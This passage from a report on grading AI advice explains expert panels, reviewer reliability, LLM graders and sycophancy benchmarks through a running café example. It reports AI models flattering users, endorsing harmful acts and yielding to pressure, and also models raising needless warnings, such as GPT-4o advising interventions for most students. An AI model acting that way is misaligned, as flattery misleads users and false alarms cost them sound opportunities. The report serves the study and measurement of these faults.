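The six physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They rated 92 percent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians had fully followed 20 percent of the warnings, partly followed 57 percent and ignored 23 percent. The panel thought only 28 percent of these responses were justified. Even if all the ignored warnings were among the 716 responses judged unjustified, the other 484 came from clinicians who had followed the warning at least in part, so the panel must often have thought they should have gone further. That judgment may be too harsh, because a written record can omit a good reason for stopping halfway, such as a patient who couldn't pay for another test.

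### Rating every option before anyone chooses

In the Penda studies, the panel judged what clinicians had done. A panel can also grade options that nobody took, as in an experiment on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

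Before recruiting participants, the researchers had five experts with 15 to 22 years in intensive care rate all 88 possible treatments from 1 ("most likely harm the patient") to 7 ("most likely help the patient"). The experts did not see the AI's advice. For 28 treatments, their ratings differed by more than three points, so they discussed the treatment and agreed on a score. The other treatments received the median rating. A treatment counted as optimal if no other treatment for that patient scored higher, and each case had one to four optimal treatments.

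The AI looked up the 100 most similar past patients and compared their death rates under each treatment. Some physicians saw the treatment with the lowest death rate, some saw two or three promising options, and some saw the one to three treatments with the highest death rates, labeled "Options to Avoid". Each physician also decided one case without advice.

| Advice | Physicians' choices that were optimal |
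|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% |

None of the three formats led to reliably different results from no advice, but physicians who saw a recommendation did significantly better than those who saw warnings. They did so even though always following the recommendations would have produced optimal choices only 31.8 percent of the time. Many physicians changed their plans to be closer to the recommendation without adopting it, and the new plans were often better.

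Warnings seem to have been harder to use. Poor warnings, including some against good treatments, turned physicians away from good plans, and the share who chose one of the listed treatments fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent. In their comments, 23 participants said they would rather be told what to do than what not to do. An objection to Maya's café would probably also help her more if it suggested the weekend stall.

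The ratings are still opinions, and Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that they are an imperfect substitute for knowing whether patients would survive. But the design suits personal advice well. Maya's panel could rate her four options (opening now, counting footfall first, running a stall and keeping the job) before anyone reads the adviser's objection. If the adviser then warns her off the option the panel rated highest, the objection can be checked against the panel's ratings even if the café never opens.

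### Blinded ratings of personal advice

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent for everyday problems, though it is less demanding. The researchers took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each, they collected the most popular reply, another highly rated reply, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They recruited 161 raters online whose jobs involve giving advice, including teachers, human resources staff, therapists and personal trainers. They call these raters experts but concede that the word may not strictly apply.

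Each rater read two requests with four replies each, without being told who wrote the replies. They scored every reply from 1 to 7 on six statements: it was likely to be effective, it was clear and thorough, it was supportive and respectful, it fitted the person's situation, it aimed to please more than to guide, and the rater would ask this source again. The raters then ranked the replies twice, once for overall effectiveness and once for benefit over the next few months.

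Both AI models beat the most popular human replies in both rankings, and the margin was wider when raters considered the longer term. GPT-4o scored slightly better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except the tendency to please.

This is reasonable evidence that people in advice-giving jobs like how AI systems give advice. It is weak evidence about whether an objection is correct, because nobody forecast a result or checked a fact, and none of the six statements covered whether the reply should have challenged the person's plan. The closest statement was about aiming to please, and the results there are worrying. In a small follow-up with 20 newer requests, three of the researchers rated GPT-4o 5.0 for aiming to please and the top human reply 3.5. They also rated GPT-4o higher, 6.3 to 4.7, on whether they would ask it again. An adviser can evidently win this kind of comparison while telling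 people what they want to hear.

Hiding the source worked only partly. When Kumar and colleagues asked at the end which replies came from an AI, raters picked the AI replies far more often than the human ones, though they also picked about a fifth of the human replies. In a second study, 49 raters compared edited versions of the replies. AI-polished human replies came first for overall effectiveness, but AI-polished AI replies came first for long-term benefit. Because the result can depend on the question, a panel that grades objections needs one precise question, fixed in advance.

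### How many reviewers it takes

Korom and colleagues had two physicians independently rate 1,387 of the visits. Their scores for history-taking were within a point of each other 78 percent of the time, but on a five-point scale this often happens by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 meaning perfect agreement. On whether a visit contained an error, kappa ranged from 0.22 to 0.29 across the four parts of the visit and averaged 0.25. The physicians had received training by video call, worked examples of every score, and regular sessions for questions.

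In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Hayward and Hofer had 14 trained internists carry out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals. The reviewers rated 22.7 percent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, and 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable. But the average of two reviewers' ratings had a reliability of only 0.34, meaning that about a third of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between cases rather than differences between reviewers. After adjusting for this disagreement and for how ill the patients already were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that better care would have given only 0.5 percent of the patients three more months in good mental condition.

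The reviewers knew that every patient had died, so hindsight may have raised the first figures as well. Disagreement alone can also make errors look common if one critical reviewer is enough to count a case as an error. If each of ten reviewers wrongly flags 6 percent of cases at random, about 46 percent of cases will get at least one flag.

Averaging several reviewers reduces the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* independent reviewers when one reviewer has reliability *r*:

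*R* = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.25 and *k* = 12, this is 3 ÷ 3.75, or exactly 0.8, a common standard for a dependable measurement.

| Reviewers | Reliability if one reviewer has 0.25 | If one reviewer has 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Kappa is close enough to *r* for a rough calculation, so a developer whose reviewers agree as little as the Penda physicians did needs about 12 reviewers to grade Maya's objection dependably. Hayward and Hofer's figure for two reviewers implies about 0.20 for one, which would require 16. The formula applies to ratings that reviewers give independently. After a discussion, their close agreement would make the panel look more reliable than it is.

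At 20 minutes per review, 12 reviewers spend a total of four hours on a single objection. A developer that wants to know how good an adviser is on average should instead have more objections reviewed, with fewer reviewers for each. Suppose it can pay for 1,200 reviews. If single-reviewer reliability is 0.25, reviewing 1,200 objections once each estimates the adviser's average rating about twice as precisely as reviewing 100 objections 12 times each, although the individual grades are unreliable. This is why the Penda study could find a real difference between two groups of clinicians even though most visits had only one reviewer.

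### Reviewers who agree and are wrong

The Spearman-Brown formula measures consistency, and reviewers can be consistent because they share a mistake. If all 12 overestimate the chance of closure by 20 points, their average will also be 20 points too high.

Members of one profession are especially likely to make the same mistakes because they see similar cases. Research on the RAND/UCLA method has found that doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it appropriate more often than other doctors do. In Maya's case, a panel of successful café owners would include only people whose cafés survived, while insolvency advisers mostly see cafés that failed. Suppose three owners say 50 percent, three accountants say 65 and three insolvency advisers say 80. The median of 65 may be wrong, but the differences between professions show the grader that the answer depends on who is asked. A panel of nine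 owners would not have shown this. Testing the panel on old cafés with known results, as with AI forecasters, would show which group is closest.

Where reviewers work also matters. Most of the 108 physicians in the first Penda study worked outside Kenya. The researchers told them what equipment the clinics had, but the physicians may still have expected more than a busy Nairobi clinic can do. The later trial used only Kenyan physicians.

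Panels can also substitute their own values for Maya's. Experts using the RAND/UCLA method weigh pain, risk and length of life for a type of patient, so they have to assume what such patients usually want. Maya has said what she wants, so the panel should use her figures. The moderator can check this by comparing each reviewer's rating with their separate forecast. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of closure at 50 percent but rates the objection 8 out of 9. Maya's threshold is 60 percent, so these answers conflict unless the reviewer has a better alternative in mind. If the moderator asks and the reviewer says nobody should risk their savings on a café, the reviewer is judging Maya's values instead of the objection.

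The simplest protection is to have the panel estimate the probability, and then to calculate the verdict from that estimate and Maya's threshold. The reviewers' ratings are still useful for whatever the calculation leaves out, such as a missing alternative or a question the adviser should have asked.

### Language models as substitutes for the panel

Human panels are too slow and expensive to review thousands of conversations, so researchers often use an LLM grader, as the UK AI Security Institute did to rate the advice in its trial. In the Penda study, Korom and colleagues compared LLM graders directly with physicians by giving GPT-4.1 and o3, two OpenAI models, the same instructions as the physicians. On errors in history-taking, agreement with a physician (kappa) was 0.28 for GPT-4.1 and 0.31 for o3, compared with 0.26 between two physicians.

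Agreeing with doctors more than they agree with each other is a low bar for a model, because one physician's rating is so noisy that even a perfect grader would correlate with it at only about 0.51 (the square root of 0.26). If kappa behaves like a correlation and the model's errors are unrelated to the physicians', o3's score implies it is about as informative as the average of 1.6 physicians' ratings. That is useful for the price, but running o3 twelve times would not replace 12 physicians, because each run would repeat most of the same mistakes.

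The models' ratings also showed a larger benefit from the tool than the physicians' ratings did, with 19 to 22 percent fewer treatment errors rather than 13 percent. Noise in the physicians' ratings may have hidden part of the real effect. Alternatively, as the researchers suggest, clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model. AI Consult runs on a model from the same company as the graders, so the two may rate the same things favorably.

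*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of LLM graders in medicine. Where researchers compared the graders with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely by task. According to the review, LLM graders may be biased towards the first answer they read, longer answers, fluent answers with weak reasoning, and answers from related models. Randomising the order of answers, hiding their source, controlling their length and combining several graders help reduce these biases.

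A preference for fluent, thorough answers could be a serious problem in grading objections, because a warning gives an adviser more to write about than an approval does. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026) had several systems advise on 800 Open University students, choosing for each between no action and steps such as a call from a tutor. Under his benchmark, no action was correct for 70 percent of the students eight weeks into the course, but GPT-4o recommended action for 73 percent, so at least 43 percent would have received a needless intervention. A standard LLM grader nevertheless ranked the systems by the quality of their prose, and put confident explanations of why a student needed a call above a correct but terse "no action".

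Atkinson works for a company that develops an alternative to such systems. He wrote the benchmark rule himself using the students' final results, so some of the "needless" calls may have been sensible on the evidence at the time. The comparison was also uneven, since a grader could reasonably prefer an answer that gives reasons to one that gives none. Still, it shows that a grader could be biased towards warnings. A developer can test for this by having each adviser write up both verdicts on the same plan, "open the café" and "keep the job", at equal length and with equal care. The grader has this bias if it prefers "keep the job" even when the evidence supports only a 40 percent chance that the café will close.

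Knowing a grader's error rates allows a correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that the raw share of answers a grader accepts is a biased estimate of the share that are right, unless the grader is perfect. In the simplest correction,

true share = (raw share − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*),

where *s* is the proportion of sound objections that the grader accepts and *f* is the proportion of unsound ones that it accepts. Fiedler warns against estimating *s* and *f* on one system and reusing them for another. Suppose adviser A writes eloquently and adviser B writes plainly, and the grader more often fails to recognise a sound objection from B.

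| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that are sound | 70% | 75% |
| Sound objections the grader accepts (*s*) | 90% | 75% |
| Unsound objections the grader accepts (*f*) | 40% | 40% |
| Raw share accepted | 75% | 66% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 70% | 53% |
| Corrected with the adviser's own error rates | 70% | 75% |

B is the better adviser, but the raw scores favour A, and correcting them with A's error rates widens the gap. Fiedler found this kind of reversal in real data, where an LLM graded two models' answers to biology questions. The closer *s* and *f* are, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch.

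To estimate *s* and *f* for each adviser, a developer needs human verdicts on a sample of that adviser's objections. Those verdicts have to be dependable, so this sample is the best place to spend money on 12 reviewers per case.

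## Tests of whether AI systems object when they should

A panel can grade objections an adviser has already made. Before releasing a new model, a developer can also give it prepared cases to find out whether it will object to bad plans and accept good ones. Most such tests measure only sycophancy, and one of the best known takes its answer key from an internet forum.

### Asking a crowd who was wrong

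People on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" describe a quarrel they were in, and strangers vote on whether they were at fault. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts whose writers voters had found at fault. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51 percent of cases.

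The researchers also gave the models 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered, and 6,560 statements about possibly harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work. An LLM grader marked whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned. When the models took a clear position on the possibly harmful acts, they endorsed them 47 percent of the time.

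According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the tests ran between March and August 2025 on models that included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the results describe an older generation. On the forum posts, the models had to choose one of two verdicts. On the other two sets, the researchers counted only replies that explicitly endorsed or criticised the act, which excluded most replies. For a typical model, the rate on advice requests is based on about 885 of the 3,027 replies. If Maya asked for help with her menu and simply got a menu, that reply would not be counted, even though it might be a missed objection. The researchers had good reason to exclude such replies, because their human annotators could not reliably tell tacit approval from neutrality. Including those replies did not change the overall pattern.

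The headline result is that AI models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, which almost certainly means 49 percentage points, not a relative increase. On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher". That would be about 58 percent if the increase is relative, or 87 percent if it is in percentage points. The paper's charts support the second reading because they label each model with its difference from the 39 percent baseline. The headline figure also matches the average of the three test results (48, 51 and 47), and on the forum posts the human rate was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated.

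Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports that AIs were twice as likely as humans to endorse people who posted on the forum. That ratio roughly fits the advice requests (87 against 39) but not the forum posts, which the researchers chose because the crowd had blamed the writer.

### What a one-sided story can establish

Forum readers see only the writer's account. People tend to leave out what counts against them, so if readers blame the writer anyway, hearing from the other person would probably not have helped the writer's case. A verdict that clears the writer is less reliable, because the other person might have supplied a fact that reversed it. Cheng and colleagues used posts whose writers the forum blamed, so their test relies on the more reliable kind of verdict.

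Even these verdicts only show what a particular group of readers thought. The researchers acknowledge that the forum may have its own norms and biases, although their results held up when they used judgments from paid online workers instead. They also took each verdict from the top comment, which makes a divided crowd look unanimous. The readers were judging blame for something that had already happened, so they might be able to judge whether Maya treated her sister fairly, but they have no special knowledge of whether her café will close.

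A bigger problem for grading objections is that every writer in the test was at fault. The test can therefore count missed objections but not false alarms, and a model that blamed everybody would get a perfect score.

ELEPHANT, an earlier benchmark by several of the same researchers, avoids this. Introduced in *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), it includes 2,000 posts whose writers the forum blamed and 2,000 whose writers it cleared. The eight models tested wrongly cleared 42 percent of the blamed writers on average, with a range from 18 to 65 percent. One blamed writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up. With both kinds of post, a grader can also count how often a model blames someone the forum cleared. But the two halves contain different stories, so a model might tell them apart by topic or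 wording without judging the conduct.

ELEPHANT also measures how models talk. Models offered emotional reassurance in 76 percent of replies to advice requests, compared with 22 percent for people, and used indirect language in 87 percent, compared with 20 percent for people. These figures are weak evidence of whether an objection was correct, since an adviser can be kind and indirect while still telling someone to keep their job. Different measures of sycophancy can also rank models in opposite orders. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic on an earlier test of whether models give up correct answers.

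### Telling the same dispute from each side

A grader can check whether an adviser contradicts itself without needing an answer key. A later version of ELEPHANT presents the same dispute in two separate conversations, each told by a different party. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a 15-year-old who got angry because their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. If a model tells each of them that they did nothing wrong, its verdict depends on who is speaking.

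The grader doesn't need to know who was right, but the test has gaps. A model that blames both parties is just as inconsistent as one that clears both, yet ELEPHANT doesn't count this as a failure. A model that answered at random would clear both parties a quarter of the time, so a low failure rate doesn't necessarily show good judgment. Clearing both may also be correct, since in some quarrels both people behaved reasonably. The comparison is fair only if the two versions contain the same facts. In the example, the mother describes a "much-needed night" with her coworkers, which her child never mentioned, and a fair judge might give that some weight.

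Klem and Peters ran the test on 1,000 disputes with ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using each model through both its consumer app and its API, the connection software developers use. DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82 percent of disputes through the API but only 43 percent in the app, while ChatGPT cleared both parties 24 percentage points more often in the app. On all of ELEPHANT's measures combined, including the ones about manner, three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app (82 against 64 percent for ChatGPT). Klem and Peters can't say which feature of the apps caused these differences. But researchers nearly always test through the API, so their results may not apply to the product Maya uses.

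In the café example, the two speakers could be Maya and her sister, who thinks opening it is a mistake. Both give the adviser the same facts about the lease, the three rival cafés and the savings. Maya asks whether to open, and her sister asks whether to talk her out of it. The chance of closure doesn't depend on who is asking, so if the adviser tells Maya it is 50 percent and tells her sister it is 70 percent, the grader knows the same day that at least one forecast is wrong.

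### Preferences, pressure and new facts

Another test changes only what the user hopes to hear. In one version Maya writes that she can't wait to open her café, and in the other that her friends keep pushing her to do it and she would be relieved to hear it was a bad idea. Wanting a café is usually part of what makes it worth opening, so the grader should state Maya's usual dollar figures in both versions. Her enthusiasm might still shift the forecast by a few points, but if the adviser gives the enthusiastic Maya a 50 percent chance of failure and the reluctant one 70 percent, it is probably telling each of them what she wants to hear.

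The opposite test changes one material fact and checks whether the advice changes too. For example, if Maya mentions her lunch contract with the hospital, the adviser should withdraw its objection. A grader should also try facts that count against the plan, such as the landlord's application to demolish the building. Otherwise, an adviser that drops its objection in response to any new fact would pass.

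*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models respond to evidence or to insistence. In its running example, a team lead wants to accuse a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose, and the AI points out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the team lead answers "I need you to take my side", the AI should keep its position. If the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it was deliberate, the AI should change its mind. Pulipaka and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, SycEval, for counting any change of answer after a rebuttal as sycophancy. That rule would count an adviser as sycophantic for withdrawing its objection after hearing about the hospital.

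A language model plays the user for five messages, adapting to the tested model's replies, and an LLM grader marks the whole conversation. The researchers tested eight models that were current in September 2026. On the 390 scenarios about sycophancy, failure rates ran from 26 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The most common fault was giving way to pressure alone, which happened in 33 percent of these scenarios on average. Every model changed its position whenever the evidence warranted it. In 94 percent of failures, the fault came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed it.

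The researchers wrote two versions of every scenario and, where they could, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. This makes the scenarios harder than average, so these rates don't estimate what happens in ordinary use. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was also one of the eight models they compared, so its 42 percent rate is probably too high relative to the others.

They then repeated the test with different standing instructions. They used another 110 scenarios to check whether the model acknowledged what the user had shared, such as fear or hurt, without distorting it or taking over the user's decision. The table shows the percentage of scenarios each model failed.

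| Instructions to the model | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold or dismissive | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| Hold to the facts, with warmth | 24.9 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 0.9 or less |

An instruction to put accuracy first nearly eliminated sycophancy but made the models much colder. The third set of instructions did reasonably well on both sycophancy and warmth, though the researchers wrote it to match their own marking rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. Coldness is a different fault from a false alarm, because an adviser can be cold even when it approves Maya's plan. The FIGS scenarios push a model to agree when it shouldn't, so they reveal little about how often it objects to a sound plan.

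### Building a matched pair

To count both errors, a grader can write two plans that differ in one fact, so that one deserves an objection and the other doesn't. Both of Maya's plans include the same street, lease, savings and hopeful tone. One sentence differs:

- **Weak plan:** "The hospital across the road has just signed a lunch contract with another café."
- **Sound plan:** "The hospital across the road has just signed a lunch contract with me."

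People who haven't seen the adviser's answers should estimate each plan's chance of closure. If they estimate 70 percent for the weak plan and 45 percent for the sound one, the pair is usable because both estimates fall outside Maya's undetermined range of 53 to 67 percent. The grader gives each plan to the adviser in several separate conversations, because the adviser's answers vary. Maya should ask outright whether to open in some conversations and ask only for help with a menu in others, to see whether the adviser raises the problem unprompted.

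The table compares five advisers. It assumes that each adviser's answer to one plan is independent of its answer to the other.

| Adviser | Objects to the weak plan | Objects to the sound plan | Gets both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to everything | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Objects to nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Cautious | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 64% |

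A test that used only weak plans would rank the adviser that objects to everything first and the cautious one second. On pairs of plans, the discerning adviser is clearly the best. If Maya follows the advice, the cautious adviser's mistakes cost her an average of $15,000 per pair, the same as those of an adviser that never objects, because a false alarm costs her more than a missed objection.

One pair isn't enough, since a model might have learned to treat any hospital contract as a good sign. A grader needs many pairs with different deciding facts, including some where the dangerous fact looks harmless, such as a lease clause that lets the landlord end the lease at a month's notice.

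A score on pairs also doesn't measure what share of an adviser's objections would be correct in real use, because half of the test plans are weak by design. If half of real plans were weak, 80 percent of the discerning adviser's objections would be correct. If only one in ten were weak, the adviser would object to 8 weak plans and 18 sound ones out of every 100 plans, so only 31 percent of its objections would be correct. To apply the test results, a developer has to estimate what share of users' plans are weak.

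### What developers measure

Developers can also grade an AI's pushback in real conversations. In the study of about 38,000 guidance conversations described at the beginning, Anthropic's classifier flagged sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Users pushed back in 21 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15 percent in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where users pushed back and 9 percent of those where they didn't, which fits the FIGS finding about pressure.

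These figures are useful because they come from people with real problems. But the classifier checked whether Claude was willing to hold its position when challenged, and some challenges contain facts that should change that position. Anthropic mentions users who respond to Claude's first assessment with a flood of one-sided detail. If Maya did this, some of the detail might be irrelevant, but some might matter, such as the hospital contract. A grader would have to separate the relevant facts from the rest before deciding whether Claude should have changed its mind. The study also gives no figure for needless objections.

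Anthropic used the patterns it found to write artificial conversations about relationships, which it used in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then tested these models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, as though the earlier replies were their own. This test is demanding because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already said. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed itself under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

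On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that it can't attribute this to the new training data, because many other things changed between the models. Anthropic also chose conversations where earlier models had failed, and such failures are partly due to chance. If Opus 4.6 was one of those models, this selection would make it look worse than it is and exaggerate the improvement. Matched pairs written in advance would avoid this problem. A developer could also make pairs from real conversations, with the users' permission, by changing one deciding fact in each.

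Anthropic says it has also begun to track honesty and respect for users' autonomy in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It considers both harder to define than sycophancy.

### A standard for when to challenge

Measuring pushback requires some view of how much an adviser should push back. Forethought's tentative rules, mentioned earlier and drafted by one author in a couple of days, cover when to challenge a user. Under these rules, the more consequential the decision and the narrower the user's view of it, the more reason the AI has to question the user's approach. It might ask whether the person should decide quickly, alone or with only the information they have. If the user has asked a clear question and given enough context, the AI should just answer it.

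The author wrote four scenarios and compared the answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with his own ideal ones. In the first, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after the safety team has found worrying but inconclusive signs in a new model. He judged the answers "fairly bad" because the AIs analysed the strategic situation in detail but seldom questioned how the executive was making the decision. They did better with a product manager who, like Maya, was restless and thinking of starting a business. He found these answers acceptable but wanted the AIs to ask more about the reasons for the restlessness. One person's opinion of four cases is only a starting point, but unlike the forum posts, the scenarios test whether an adviser notices that the user has asked the wrong question.

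Part of the standard conflicts with the preference test. Forethought suggests that the AI should be slower to raise a new consideration if the user is unlikely to welcome it. An adviser that followed this rule could warn a reluctant Maya about the lease but not an enthusiastic one, who needs the warning more. The standard partly guards against this by adding that the AI should speak up whenever a person of integrity would feel obliged to. A grader could set a stricter rule that lets the user's mood affect the AI's tone and which side issues it raises, but never its forecast or whether it mentions a fact that would change the decision.

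### Why users' ratings don't settle it

Three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 2,405 participants, show why asking users to grade an adviser fails, even though it is the easiest method. In two of them, people imagined they had written a forum post and been blamed by the crowd, then read a reply that either sided with them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict they had been in with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to justify their actions or to condemn them.

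People who got the agreeable version felt more in the right, by 1.0 point on a seven-point scale in the real conflicts and by 1.5 to 2.0 points in the imagined ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.5 points in the real conflicts and 1.0 to 1.5 in the imagined ones. Yet they rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality, and often described the agreeable AI as "objective" or "honest". In the imagined disputes, the replies they rated higher were the ones the crowd thought were wrong.

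The experiments had no neutral version because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from the agreement and how much from the condemnation. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts either, so some participants may have been in the right, and the critical chatbot may have persuaded them to apologise unnecessarily.

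In the real conflicts, the agreeable chatbot's replies scored 0.46 points higher for quality. If people react the same way to objections about their plans, an adviser that objects to 40 of every 100 plans would average about 0.18 points less than one that never objects, even if all 40 objections were sound. A developer that released whichever version users rated higher would therefore choose the one that never objects.

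Hall and Hart found something similar in an experiment that Lee (2026) describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article whose title means roughly "It is people who choose the AI that agrees". Each of 438 participants discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. Participants given the agreeing chatbot enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again, while those given the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The popular model's effects were close to those of the agreeing chatbot.

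These results don't show that the challenging chatbot gave better advice. People's reports that they learned something are also user ratings, and the chatbot challenged people whether or not they were right. Writing more about a problem may well help someone think, but it doesn't show that they reached a better answer.

Rewarding advisers for challenging people would therefore replace one bias with another. Someone whose partner mistreats them may ask an AI whether they are overreacting, and an adviser that disputes every user's account would tell them they are. False alarms also lead people to ignore warnings, which may be one reason doctors override more than half of their software's alerts. If Maya has a signed contract with the hospital, an adviser that talks her out of the café costs her $22,500 on average, even if she feels she learned a lot from the conversation.

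## Trials that follow people after the advice

To learn how advice affects people's lives, researchers have to follow them after the conversation and compare them with people who got different advice or none. If researchers assign the advice at random, the groups start out alike, and any later difference too large to be chance must come from the advice. Trials of AI advice have usually tested a whole conversation or a whole assistant, which makes it hard to trace a result to one objection.

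### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

For the UK AI Security Institute's trial, Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 UK residents, broadly representative of the population, in July 2025 and randomly assigned them to nine conditions. In eight, participants discussed their health, career or relationships with a chatbot. Its instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, asked for specific and practical advice, and included personal information about the participant. In the ninth, participants talked about a hobby. About 95 percent of participants returned two to three weeks later. The chatbot ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so newer models might give different advice and persuade people more or less often.

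A second model checked every message for harmful advice before the participant saw it. To train this grader, the researchers hired clinicians, occupational coaches and family counsellors to rate about 6,700 sample answers from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). The professionals often disagreed (kappa was between 0.11 and 0.35, depending on the subject). The researchers discarded the least consistent raters and the most disputed answers, then trained a small open model on the remaining 6,274 answers. It chose the exact harm level 70 percent of the time and told safe answers from harmful ones 96 percent of the time. The second figure overstates the grader's accuracy because that test left out the borderline answers at level 2.

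After checking the flagged messages by hand, the researchers judged 0.09 percent of all messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one of them. These figures omit any harm that the grader missed. They also omit the adviser's false alarms, because the grader looked only for departures from professional best practice. "Keep your job" would nearly always pass as safe, even if the evidence supported a 40 percent chance of closure and the advice cost Maya 30,000 dollars on average.

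Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share of people who said they followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. The other two instructions made no reliable difference. People were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, so they might be more likely to follow objections, which are often surprising. But the researchers did not vary surprise at random, and they relied on people's own reports of whether they followed the advice.

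Other experiments suggest that people are harder to persuade. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) had 400 people choose a pension portfolio before and after seeing a recommendation. A person who started ten points further from the recommendation than another was still about nine points further away afterwards. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

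Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing by combining 90 questionnaire items into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. The people who followed advice may simply have been more ready to improve their lives. In every condition, roughly 6 to 8 percent of people developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety.

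### What an average hides

This result doesn't show whether the chatbot's objections were right. Suppose an adviser objects to 100 café plans and everyone drops their plan. Half the cafés would have had a 70 percent chance of closing, and half a 50 percent chance. The adviser saves each person in the first half 15,000 dollars on average and costs each person in the second half the same amount. Its average effect is zero, as if it had said nothing.

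Wellbeing after two or three weeks is also a poor measure of whether an objection was correct. Maya would probably not have signed a lease by then. Hearing that her plan is likely to fail may upset her whether or not it is true, and a mistaken objection might leave her relieved to have made a decision.

A trial in Kenya shows that an average effect near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 owners of small businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and clothing shops. In 2023 the researchers gave 322 of them an AI assistant on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 received business guides, which people in such studies rarely use. The researchers then surveyed everyone's revenue and profits four times over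 about two months. The table gives the assistant's effect on an index of revenue and profits, in standard deviations.

| Owners | Effect of the assistant | 95 percent range | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No clear change |
| Weaker half before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly 10 percent lower |
| Stronger half before the trial | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | About 15 percent higher |

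The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones, because the range for the gain includes zero. Otis and colleagues had planned the comparison between the two halves in advance, and the difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

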